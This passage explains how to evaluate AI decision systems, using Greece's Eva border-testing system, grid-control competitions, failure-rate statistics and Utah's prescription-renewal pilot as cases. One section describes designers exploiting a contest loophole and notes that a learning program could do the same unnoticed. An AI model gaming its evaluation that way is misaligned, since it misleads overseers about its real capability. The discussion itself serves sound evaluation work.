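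Back-testing means running a system on old records to see what it would have recommended. It is cheap, puts nobody at risk and will expose a system that is plainly bad. But the records contain only the results of decisions that people made. Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, trained a program on data from 216 countries and territories and compared its recommendations with the lockdowns and travel restrictions that governments had imposed. Such a comparison can show where the program and the governments disagreed, but not how many people would have fallen ill if a government had followed the program, because no government did.

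Simulation calculates the missing consequences. Kao, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning*, trained a program in a model of Tokyo, Osaka, Okinawa and Hokkaido. The model used equations to move people in each region between five states, from susceptible to removed, and linked the regions through transport hubs. In such a model, a program can try policies that no government would risk. But the results can be no more accurate than the equations. This matters less for a grid, where engineers know the physics, than for an epidemic, where nobody has a reliable equation for how people will react to a new travel ban. One could therefore reasonably rank simulation below back-testing in public health.

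In shadow mode, a system runs on live data and records what it would have done, while decisions still follow the existing rule. This exposes practical faults that a test on cleaned historical data would miss. In the months before Greece's system started, 51% of the daily testing figures and 12% of the daily death figures from the countries concerned were undefined. Spain's series for late May contained a large negative number of deaths, a correction to earlier totals. Researchers later cleaned these figures, so a back-test would have used better data than any official had at the time.

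Shadow mode is an almost complete test of forecasts, because the true value becomes known later whatever the system predicted. It is much less complete for decisions. For example, if a shadow system would have tested a traveller whom the existing rule let through, nobody finds out whether she was infected.

Randomised live use closes that gap. The agency assigns each case, day or district to a rule at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and compares the results. Luo and colleagues came close to this in their trials of building cooling, where the AI system and the ordinary controller ran the buildings on alternate days. Randomising is harder when a decision about one person affects others. An infected traveller whom one rule misses can infect people who came in under the other rule, which makes the difference between the rules harder to measure. An agency can avoid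 much of this by assigning whole islands or whole weeks to a rule, but then it has far fewer results to compare. Grid operators will not cut off customers at random for a trial.

### How Greece's system chose travellers

Greece decided to reopen its borders on 1 July 2020 because it could no longer afford to lose tourism, according to WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022), but it could not test every traveller. Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek data scientist in Los Angeles, e-mailed the prime minister to offer help, according to Nature's *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021). He and his colleagues built a system nicknamed Eva, which ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until the end of October.

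Every household had to complete an online form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the country and region it came from, its point and date of entry, and the age group and sex of the person who completed the form. In August and September, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day, give or take 12,784, and Greece tested about 17% of the households that arrived. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper on the design by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, puts this at roughly 5,400 tests a day.

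Eva sorted travellers into types, which at first were countries. Once a week, it used a statistical procedure called LASSO regression to find regions, age groups or sexes whose recent test results were worse than their country's average. If the procedure picked out Madrid, for instance, Spain became two types, "Madrid" and "not Madrid". It separated a handful of regions this way but never created a type based on age or sex, although press accounts, including Nature's editorial, describe these as part of the selection. The designers think this is probably because one person completed the form for a whole family, so the age and sex on it often belonged to someone other than the person tested.

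The next step was to estimate each type's infection rate every day from the last 14 days of available results. Because a raw percentage is so unstable for small groups, Eva blended it with the average for similar countries:

estimate = (S × m + n × r) / (S + n)

Here n is the number of recent tests of that type, r is the share that were positive, and m is the average rate across types, which gets the same weight as S tests. Suppose m is 0.2% and S is 300. If one of 50 tests is positive, the raw rate is 2% and the estimate is 0.46%. If 100 of 5,000 tests are positive, the raw rate is still 2%, but the estimate is 1.9%. The average counts for more than a type's own rate until that type has S tests.

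The designers preferred this simple formula to gradient boosting, a more powerful machine-learning method, partly because of an experiment with data from late August. When they added one invented positive case from one country and retrained the gradient-boosting model, its estimate for an unrelated country fell by 81% and its estimate for another rose by 504%. The first estimate had been above 3%, high enough to start a discussion of travel restrictions. Officials would have struggled to explain to that country's government why one traveller from elsewhere had changed the result.

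### Tests reserved for poorly known types

Eva gave each type of traveller a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. The score included uncertainty because testing only the types with the highest estimated rates would, after a few days, leave no recent results for the others, and an outbreak in one of them could go unnoticed. Eva assigned one test to the highest-scoring type, recalculated that type's score, and repeated this until it ran out of tests or travellers. Within each type, it selected individuals at random.

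Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so a type of traveller with an uncertain estimate would otherwise have kept its high score all day and received thousands of tests before the first result came back. To prevent this, Eva reduced the uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. When the designers reran the choices for 1 September without this correction, Eva tested over half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.9. With the correction, it tested nearly all the travellers from the second country and very few from the first.

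After an early surge, about 40% of tests went to travellers who would not have been chosen on estimated risk alone. Some of the designers' Greek collaborators initially thought these tests wasteful. The team adjusted the program so that every type of traveller with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight, which it considered roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. That is optimistic, because 500 tests will find no cases about 8% of the time when the true rate is 0.5%, and at least one case about 39% of the time when it is 0.1%. The minimum gave the team some data on these types, but not enough by itself to classify them reliably.

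Eva was a bounded system in most important respects. Health officials set the number of tests available at each port, and the program could only decide which arriving travellers to test. These limits sometimes produced odd results. On one day, Eva tested many travellers of the type it rated safest because they had landed at a port with plenty of tests.

### The results and their uncertainty

The designers compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that tested travellers roughly in proportion to cases per head, deaths per head or the share of positive tests in their home country. The table shows how many infected travellers each rule would have found with the same number of tests, as a percentage of Eva's total. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

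| Rule | August and September | Eva's advantage | October | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% ± 8.7 | 1.85 times | 73.4% ± 11.0 | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head | 69.0% ± 9.4 | 1.45 times | 91.5% ± 11.7 | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% ± 10.6 | 1.37 times | 88.8% ± 10.5 | 1.13 times |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% ± 9.3 | 1.25 times | 87.1% ± 10.4 | 1.14 times |

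Eva's advantage over random testing at the height of the season could have been anything from about 1.4 to 2.7 times, taking two standard deviations either side of the estimate. The range is wide, but Eva does better throughout it. In October the corresponding ranges for all three rules based on national statistics include 100%, so those rules might have done just as well as Eva. Bastani and colleagues calculated the uncertainty on worst-case assumptions, so the true ranges are probably narrower.

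The advantage shrank in October because tests were less scarce. Greece tested about 18% of arrivals at the height of the season and 31% in October. If a country can test everybody, it gains nothing by choosing carefully whom to test. An agency that measured Eva's benefit in August and expected the same in October would have overestimated it, even though the program had not become any worse.

The right comparison depends on what the agency would otherwise do. Greece originally planned to test at random, so 1.85 is the relevant figure there. A country that already selected travellers by national statistics should expect the smaller gain of 1.25 to 1.45 times. Secondary accounts tended to report a larger figure. Nature reported that Eva found two to four times as many infected travellers as random testing during the peak season, but the preprint gives this as the most Eva achieved at peak times,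 not the average. A company selling a system also has an incentive to compare its best days with the weakest alternative, so an agency should choose the comparison before it sees the results.

The designers had also built the three statistical rules themselves, and someone else might have built a better one. To test this, they trained several models to predict from public data which countries had more than 0.5% of travellers infected. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, models using only the epidemic figures scored between 0.50 and 0.52. A model that could also learn how each country differed from the others scored 0.62. This suggests that public figures were a poor guide to infection among tourists, who tend to be younger than the general population and mostly had no symptoms. But the models were predicting Eva's own estimates, so errors in those estimates would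 also have lowered the scores.

### Estimating what another rule would have found

Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so the comparisons in the table are estimates. The designers used inverse propensity weighting, a method that gives a case more weight if the system was unlikely to find it. If group k contains travellers of one type on one day, the estimated number of cases that another rule would have found is

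N = Σ xₖ × qₖ / pₖ

where xₖ is the number of cases the system found in the group, pₖ is the probability that the system tested a member of it, and qₖ is the probability that the other rule would have done so. Setting every qₖ to 1 gives an estimate of all infections among the travellers.

Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive. The system gives each of the 200 travellers in group A a 0.5 probability of being tested, and each of the 800 in group B a probability of 0.1. It uses 100 tests on group A and finds 10 cases, then uses 80 on group B and finds 4. Dividing the cases by the testing probabilities gives an estimate of about 20 infections in group A and 40 in group B, or 60 altogether. Using the same 180 tests at random would find 18% of those infections, or 10.8. The system's 14 cases are therefore about 1.3 times as many as random testing would have found.

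The estimate is sensitive to chance in the group with few tests. If the system had found 5 cases in group B instead of 4, the estimated advantage would have fallen to 1.19; with 3 cases, it would have risen to 1.44. One traveller's result matters this much because each case in group B represents ten infections. At a testing probability of 0.01, each would represent a hundred. To make the estimates steadier, Eva's designers left out the most extreme 2.5% of weights, both from Eva's own total and from the others, but the estimates therefore no longer cover every traveller.

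The method's main advantage for checking an AI system is that it does not rely on the system's own estimates of risk, so a program that misjudged every country would still be assessed fairly. It does require that travellers within each group be chosen for testing purely at random. Border guards could also test people on their own judgement, and if they had often picked travellers who were coughing, the cases they found would have been counted as representing too many others. Guards chose only 0.6% of arrivals this way, and the designers removed them from the analysis. A larger problem was that about 18% of the people who filed forms never turned up, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so the designers had to estimate arrivals from how many of the selected travellers appeared.

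The method fails completely if the system never tests a group that the other rule would have tested. Suppose the system in the example spends all 180 tests on group A. It finds 18 of the 20 infections there, four more cases than before, but produces no data on group B, so the formula would have to divide zero by zero for that group. Leaving out untested groups can make a system look better the less it explores. Someone who left out group B would estimate 20 infections in total and conclude that random testing would have found 3.6, which would make the system appear five times better. Its real advantage would be 18 to 10.8, or 1.67 times, because random testing would also have found some of the 40 infections in group B.

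Deliberate randomness therefore helps the auditor as well as the system. The tests that Eva's collaborators had thought wasteful gave Eva recent data on every common type and also let auditors estimate how well random testing would have done. For this check, an agency has to store the probability of each choice along with the choice itself, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the probabilities later from a list of people tested.

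Random tests can also come from a survey outside the system. *Local prevalence of transmissible SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Nicholson, Lehmann and Padellini, 2021) used REACT, a survey that tested people in England at random, to correct the bias in ordinary test results. The paper fitted its model to the survey's figures for large regions and held back the local figures to check the model's local estimates. A separate survey costs more than a few random tests within the system, but it still works if the system has left out a group entirely.

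Grid operators can do less of this. They can randomise small choices when every option is safe, such as which of two batteries responds first to a minor change in frequency, and compare the results. They cannot randomise load-shedding decisions, so evidence on those will have to come mainly from simulation and the few times load shedding happens.

### Where Eva's authority stopped

Eva divided the tests without human approval, but it could only identify candidates for the "grey list" of countries whose travellers needed a negative test before departing for Greece. The national COVID-19 taskforce typically discussed a country once its estimated infection rate passed 0.5%, and the prime minister's office then reviewed and authorised the decision. Eva therefore had two of the four levels of authority, acting alone within limits on tests and only advising on countries.

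There were good reasons for the difference. A wrongly assigned test delays a traveller by a day or two and costs the state a little money, while putting a country on the grey list cut arrivals from it by about 39% within a week and could offend its government. The designers considered calculating an ideal threshold that weighed infections against lost visitors, but found it hard to get officials to say how many lost tourists they would accept to prevent one infection. The officials preferred to keep some flexibility to consider other factors.

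Greece put ten countries on the list that summer. The designers estimate that acting early kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% (± 1.2) of the number Eva caught in August and September. This figure is weaker evidence than the comparison with random testing. It assumes that officials without Eva would have listed the same countries nine days later, the typical delay before a rise among travellers showed up in public case figures. It also relies on a model to predict how many people would have come from each country, and how many would have been infected, if Greece had not listed it. The model used gradient boosting, which the designers had thought too erratic for daily estimates, but here they applied it to different data and tested it on cases it had not seen.

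The civil protection ministry also combined the estimates with travellers' destinations to decide where in Greece to send mobile testing teams and, if necessary, tighten social distancing rules. Bastani and colleagues do not compare the estimates with another method for these uses. A good record at choosing which travellers to test is some reason to trust the estimates, but it does not show that they improved these other decisions.

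### What remains unproven

The people who evaluated Eva had also built it. They worked unpaid on a project that the Greek government had commissioned, according to Penn LDI's *LDI/Wharton-USC Collaborative Plays Key Role in Greece's COVID-19 Response*. They declared no financial interest, but Drakopoulos was an unpaid adviser to the government and five of his co-authors sat on its taskforce. They therefore had reason to hope for a good result. Nature, which published the study in 2021, listed independent verification of Eva's accuracy among the remaining challenges.

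Outsiders can do part of that work. The designers published their code, along with data that group travellers by country, point of entry and two-day period. Privacy law protects the finer data behind the exact results, so anyone who wants them needs permission from the Greek civil protection ministry. The restriction is reasonable for records about identifiable people, but it lets one of the parties with a stake in the result control who may check it.

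Eva also ran for only one summer, against one virus and before any vaccine was available. Its advantage changed considerably between September and October. Three months of ordinary operation provide even weaker evidence about rare failures. Eva came closest to shadow mode by running three parallel copies of the program, one of which held new code that the team had not yet verified. That copy helped the team test software changes safely, but it was not a trial of the whole system before Eva received authority. The designers did run a pilot before then.

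A bigger limitation is that the evaluation counted infected travellers caught at the border, while the government ultimately wanted fewer infections in the country. Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, told Knowledge at Wharton that Eva had helped keep case numbers very low for most of the summer. In November cases rose sharply and Greece went into a second lockdown. Neither the low summer numbers nor the November rise shows how much Eva contributed, because nobody knows what case numbers would have been with random testing.

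Finally, the comparisons leave out the burden on travellers. Those selected had to isolate while they waited for their results, which took 24 to 48 hours according to the preprint. USC Marshall's *A Data-Driven Reopening*, from the designers' own university, said they would usually be on their way within 24 hours. Random testing would have isolated about as many people, but with an equal chance of selection for everyone arriving at a port. Eva concentrated the burden on people from particular countries and regions, and tested nearly everyone from those it rated most dangerous. Even in a group with ten times the average infection rate, about 98% of those isolated would not have been infected. The number of cases Eva found does not show whether this was fair.

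## What a good record proves about rare failures

Eva, the Greek border-testing system, ran for 87 days. Even if it had run without a serious failure, that record could not have ruled out a failure rate of about one a month. For the same statistical reason, any agency can learn only a limited amount about the risk of disaster by watching a system work well.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its decisions, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability that it makes n decisions without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against a high failure rate because a bad system would be unlikely to produce one. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot reject, the 95% upper limit, is the solution of

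(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a record with no failures. The true rate may be much lower.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Failure-free decisions needed | Time at ten decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 days |
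| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 820 years |

A system with one failure on its record needs about 47,000 decisions, or 13 years, to establish the same limit of 1 in 10,000. Even a system that fails on average only once in 100,000 decisions, ten times better than the agency requires, has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in its first 30,000.

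For disasters, the agency has to count years instead of decisions, because a system that makes decisions often can pass the test quickly and still fail too often. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in 104 days. But if it fails once in 10,000 decisions, it fails every five weeks, which no grid operator would accept. If the agency can tolerate one blackout in twenty years, it needs sixty years without one.

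### Decisions that fail together

The rule of three treats every decision as a separate test. But ten decisions made on the same day share the same weather, sensors and software, so if one is wrong, the others may well be wrong too. Suppose the conditions that cause failures last a week at a time. Eight years of decisions then amount to only about 430 separate tests. Even if none of those decisions failed, there could plausibly be one bad week about every three years, in which all 70 decisions could be wrong.

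Dependence is usually only partial. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this, which replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of decisions in each group and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With ten decisions a day and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 decisions are worth about 5,500 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

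Software updates shorten the record further. If a developer retrains a model every year, each version makes only 3,650 decisions at ten a day, and a year without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,200. An agency can reasonably carry over some confidence from one version to a similar one, but it can't use the rule to calculate how much.

### Changes in conditions

A system's record also depends on the conditions in which it operated. Suppose a grid controller never fails in calm weather but gets 1% of its decisions during storms wrong. If storms account for 1% of its decisions, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If that share grows to 5%, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000, although the controller has not changed. A record of 30,000 decisions from before the increase would give the operator little warning, because only 300 would have been made during storms,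 and even a clean record on those 300 would leave a 1% failure rate in storms plausible.

This is a mild case of distribution shift. In a worse case, the same measurements start to mean something different, as can happen when a new variant of a virus appears. Omicron, which displaced the Delta variant of the coronavirus around the end of 2021, spread faster and sent a smaller share of infected people to hospital.

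Suppose a system plans hospital beds two weeks ahead, having learned that cases double every ten days and that 4% of them need a bed. With 1,000 new cases a day, it predicts about 106 admissions a day in two weeks. If those cases instead come from a new variant that doubles every three days but puts only 2% of cases in hospital, the true figure will be about 508, nearly five times the prediction, even though the variant is half as severe. A count of 1,000 cases is ordinary, so a monitor that checks whether the inputs are in their usual range would not intervene. Continuous statistical monitoring of the system's errors could reveal the change, but only after some of the patients had arrived.

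### The Iberian blackout

Grids can also change in ways that make old experience misleading. On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power, about 25,600 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. The official investigation found a combination of causes, none of which involved AI. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because excessive voltage brought the grid down, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). (ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators.)

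Voltage is the electrical pressure on a line. Lightly loaded lines tend to push it up, while power stations and devices called shunt reactors can pull it down. Earlier that day, French and Spanish operators had followed an agreed procedure to control oscillations on the grid. It worked, but it also lightened the load on the lines, and voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while voltage was low and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected.

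Many wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage because their effect on it depended on their power output rather than the voltage itself. Some conventional power stations also failed to control it as required. The margin for error was small because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and some generators disconnected themselves not far above 435.

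At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. It lost another 727 in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 across five provinces a second after that. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding voltage down, so voltage rose and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is meant for power shortages, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. Its record in earlier shortages, however good, was a poor guide to this event. A learning system trained on Europe's past blackouts would have had the same problem, because none of them had been of this kind. ENTSO-E recommended updating the automatic defences to handle fast voltage changes.

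### Learning to run a simulated grid

Simulation can give a program decades of experience in days. It is also the only safe place for much of the training. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and nobody can let a program make its early mistakes on a real grid. RTE, the French transmission operator, therefore started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network.

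The task is to keep a simulated grid supplied for a week. At each five-minute step, a program receives the state of the whole network and can rearrange connections at substations, switch lines on or off, and change the output of power stations. Lines that stay overloaded for too long disconnect, which sends their power onto other lines and can start a cascade. The program fails if customers lose supply. It can test an action in the simulator before committing to it, but it is not told which line will fail next.

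The networks grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest at the end of 2020, which attracted more than 300 participants. One track included an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other tested programs on mixes of renewable and conventional power that were absent from their training. Programs scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a program that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for cutting costs.

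A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 on unfamiliar power mixes. A conventional expert system scored about 25 against the opponent. Marot and colleagues call one of the demonstrations "super-human", but the winning averages were well below the score for completing every week.

### A controller that learned nothing

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of the five top-ranked entries in the 2026 contest, which used a network with 186 lines. The entry completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, or 91%. The test is deliberately severe, with an attack scheduled about every 32 hours in each of three regions, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of how often a real grid would black out under such a controller.

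The controller lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable power and changes to power stations' output. It has no learned decision rule. Its designers tried adding learned components but detected no benefit. A program trained to choose actions directly got worse with training. Models trained to predict whether the grid would survive scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Other researchers are still pursuing learning, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) presents a controller inspired by AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

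Simulation does solve the problem of sample size. Even if the controller had completed all 208 weeks without a blackout, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its blackout rate at one every 69 weeks. Lowering that limit to one every twenty years would take about 3,130 weeks without a blackout. The controller needs only about 84 seconds of computing per simulated week, so it could make all the decisions for those weeks in about three days.

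These weeks would be evidence about the simulator, though, where a program can do well for reasons unrelated to running a grid. The contest's rules cancel an attack on a region if one of the lines that can be attacked there is already out of service. The designers of the 2026 controller noticed this and made the controller keep one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid was not too heavily loaded. Over 764 practice weeks, the grid suffered 62 attacks with this trick and 2,378 without it, and the controller completed 706 weeks rather than 679.

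Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose all this and warn that a real attacker could choose another line and take advantage of the missing one. Here people found the loophole and used it knowingly, but a learning program could find a similar one without anyone realising why its score had improved. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) raises a related problem, describing many existing methods as partly adjusted to particular competitions.

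*RL2Grid* (2025) presents a newer benchmark, designed with grid operators, that adds safety rules based on their practice. The paper finds that existing methods still struggle with the physical constraints of real systems.

### Evidence from outside the simulator

None of the contest results involved a real grid. The EU's AI4REALNET project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, is meant to bring such methods closer to use in control rooms. RTE and TenneT, another transmission operator, are partners. The project covers electricity, railways and air traffic, and considers arrangements ranging from full human control to full AI control. By September 2025, it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, all for simulated environments, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

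One of the project's tools tries to predict when an AI agent is about to fail, which would help in deciding when to hand control to a person. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the partners had tested the components within the project and planned to combine them on a computer at RTE that April. This would test whether the components work together, but not whether they can run a grid. CORDIS's *Large scale operational validation and upscaling of state-of-the-art (Generative) AI tools* describes EU funding announced for 2027 to validate AI tools at demonstration sites and on operational grids.

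A project in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closer to live control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and could take less than 20 milliseconds to propose voltage changes and ways to reduce losses. It was evaluated in numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These are better evidence than studies on an invented network because the data include the real grid's peculiarities. But calculating what an action would have done is closer to shadow mode than to a trial in which the system acts and engineers measure the result.

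### One system and many

Even a successful live trial of one system would leave open what happens when many operators install one. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, describe the RAND simulations in which a grid's performance slipped as AI spread. Their model has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to consume. It runs as follows:

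1. The program picks one operator at random to revise its decision, unless a communications fault has cut that operator off.
2. The operator chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(T × u), where u is the option's payoff and T is a constant. It therefore usually picks a good option but occasionally a poor one.
3. The program recalculates the welfare of the whole system, with a large penalty for any gap between production and consumption.

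Operators with AI could choose any option, while those without it could choose only options close to their current one. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI users of each kind.

With one AI user of each kind, welfare rose slowly and steadily. With three, it reached its highest level quickly and was fairly stable, although one passage of the paper gives this number as six. As the number grew further, more runs dropped towards a much worse level, with a welfare score roughly 300 times as far below zero.

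The cause was the size of the occasional mistake. An operator restricted to small changes can make only a small mistake, which the next operator can correct, but an operator with the full range of options can make one so large that the others may be unable to make up for it before someone makes another. The operators without AI steadied the system because they could make only small changes. RAND's summary for general readers says that they struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves, but the model does not simulate interpretation at all.

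When the researchers restricted the AI users to small changes too, the runs became stable, but welfare settled more than 60 times as far below zero as in the best runs. Limiting the rate of change may therefore prevent a collapse but considerably reduce performance. The researchers suggest a somewhat looser limit might do better.

This is weak evidence about real grids. The study is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also tested three other benefits of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to choose the best option), and none caused the slip. In the harmful case, "AI" means only a wider choice of actions. Still, the model gives a clear example of a system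 that performs well in every small trial and badly once it becomes common.

Shared software creates a similar problem without any interaction between operators. Suppose each of a hundred 20-megawatt batteries fails on average once in 10,000 days. If they fail independently, the grid loses 20 megawatts about every 100 days, which it can easily handle. If they all run the same program and fail on the same unusual input, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts at once about every 27 years. Each battery has the same failure rate in both cases, so no trial of a single battery could distinguish the two.

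### Alternatives to waiting sixty years

Engineers do not observe a new power station for sixty years before they connect it, and it would be unreasonable to demand this of AI alone. One alternative is to test a system on many simulated extreme events. Suppose a certain kind of storm comes once in twenty years, and a controller gets through 300 varied simulations of it without a failure. By the rule of three, it should fail in at most 1% of such storms, or once in 2,000 years. Simulation takes far less time than waiting for real storms, but the estimate depends on how realistic the simulations are and covers only the kinds of disaster that someone thought to simulate. Tests built around power shortages would not have prepared a controller for the voltage collapse in Spain.

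People make mistakes too, so in principle an AI system only has to do better than they do, but this standard does not reduce the amount of evidence required. If operators fail once in 10,000 decisions, showing that an AI system is no worse still takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure. For the most serious events, the human failure rate is also unknown. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

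AI systems could at least take the same examination as human operators. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, and expert instructors help evaluate them. Grid operators also train on simulators and could do something similar. But an examiner who passes a trainee assumes that someone who handles the test cases sensibly will also handle similar cases sensibly. Experience with people supports that assumption, but nobody has comparable experience with a new AI system. A hundred copies of a program might also make the same mistake in the same minute, which is unlikely with a hundred human operators.

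The most convincing alternative to a long record is an engineering argument that damage will be limited whatever the failure rate. Run-time assurance is one example, since its proof of safety does not depend on how often the complex controller makes mistakes. Such arguments depend on premises, including that the equipment is set up as the designers assumed. In Spain, many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. But engineers can inspect settings and test relays in days, without waiting for sixty years of operation.

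A clean record is also more useful when engineering limits cap the damage a system can do. If an operator can show that a wrong decision by a battery controller would cost at most a few thousand dollars, it might accept one failure in 1,000 decisions. At ten independent decisions a day, 300 days without a failure would be enough to support that limit. If the same controller could black out a city, the operator might want a limit of one in a million, and no trial of practical length could show that the controller meets it.

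## Rules for granting more authority

A good record can justify giving a system more authority over decisions that can do only limited damage, but someone has to decide how good the record must be. If an agency decides this after seeing the results, it can usually find a measure on which the system did well. Staged delegation therefore relies on expansion conditions, which are tests people write in advance that a system must pass before it gets more authority.

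### The parts of an expansion condition

Suppose a controller proposes settings for a 20-megawatt battery, and an operator has to approve each one. A complete condition for letting it act alone might read as follows:

- The measure is the cost of balancing the grid, compared with the cost under the existing rule.
- The threshold is a saving of at least 5%.
- The sample is 200 days, assigned at random to the controller or the rule.
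- The judge is an engineer who neither built the controller nor operates it.
- The grant is permission to act alone with up to 5 megawatts for six months.

If the sample is not fixed in advance, a developer can keep a trial going until there is a run of good days, then stop. A vague grant of authority may also let a controller that performed well with 5 megawatts soon control 20.

The threshold also has to reflect how certain the agency wants to be. Suppose a condition requires reviewers to agree with a system in more than 98% of 250 cases. A system with 246 agreements passes, at 98.4%, but a true rate as low as 96.4% is still plausible at the usual 95% level. An agency that wanted to be confident of 98% would have to allow at most one disagreement in 250. It could write the stricter condition as

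n ≥ N, L ≥ θ and s = 0

where n is the number of cases, N the minimum number, L the lower 95% limit on the agreement rate, θ the threshold, and s the number of errors from a list of dangerous ones. The last part is necessary because an average can hide a single error that would kill someone.

### Capability and permission

Passing a test changes only what a system is permitted to do, not its capability. A system must be capable of a task before an agency permits it to do that task, but the agency also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do and whether its staff could take over. An agency might therefore never permit a program to carry out load shedding, even if the program can write a sensible plan for it.

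An AI system's permissions can also shrink while its capabilities stay the same. Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed two drugs from the permitted list, butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats. The system could presumably process a flecainide renewal just as well after the change as before.

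### Utah's prescription pilot

The Doctronic pilot in Utah has unusually clear written steps for moving an AI system from supervised to independent decisions, though it has nothing to do with epidemics. A 2024 law created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

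The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to her pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must pass her to a doctor.

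This is a bounded decision. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list had about 190 drugs. In the agreement, human review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and doctors review every one afterwards.
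3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. The state's description matches the agreement.

The largest increase in authority comes between the first two phases, when the system goes from acting after approval to acting alone within limits. A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the pills. Pharmacists provide some protection in every phase because they can refer a renewal to a doctor before the patient gets the drug. The move to phase three reduces the checking without increasing the system's authority.

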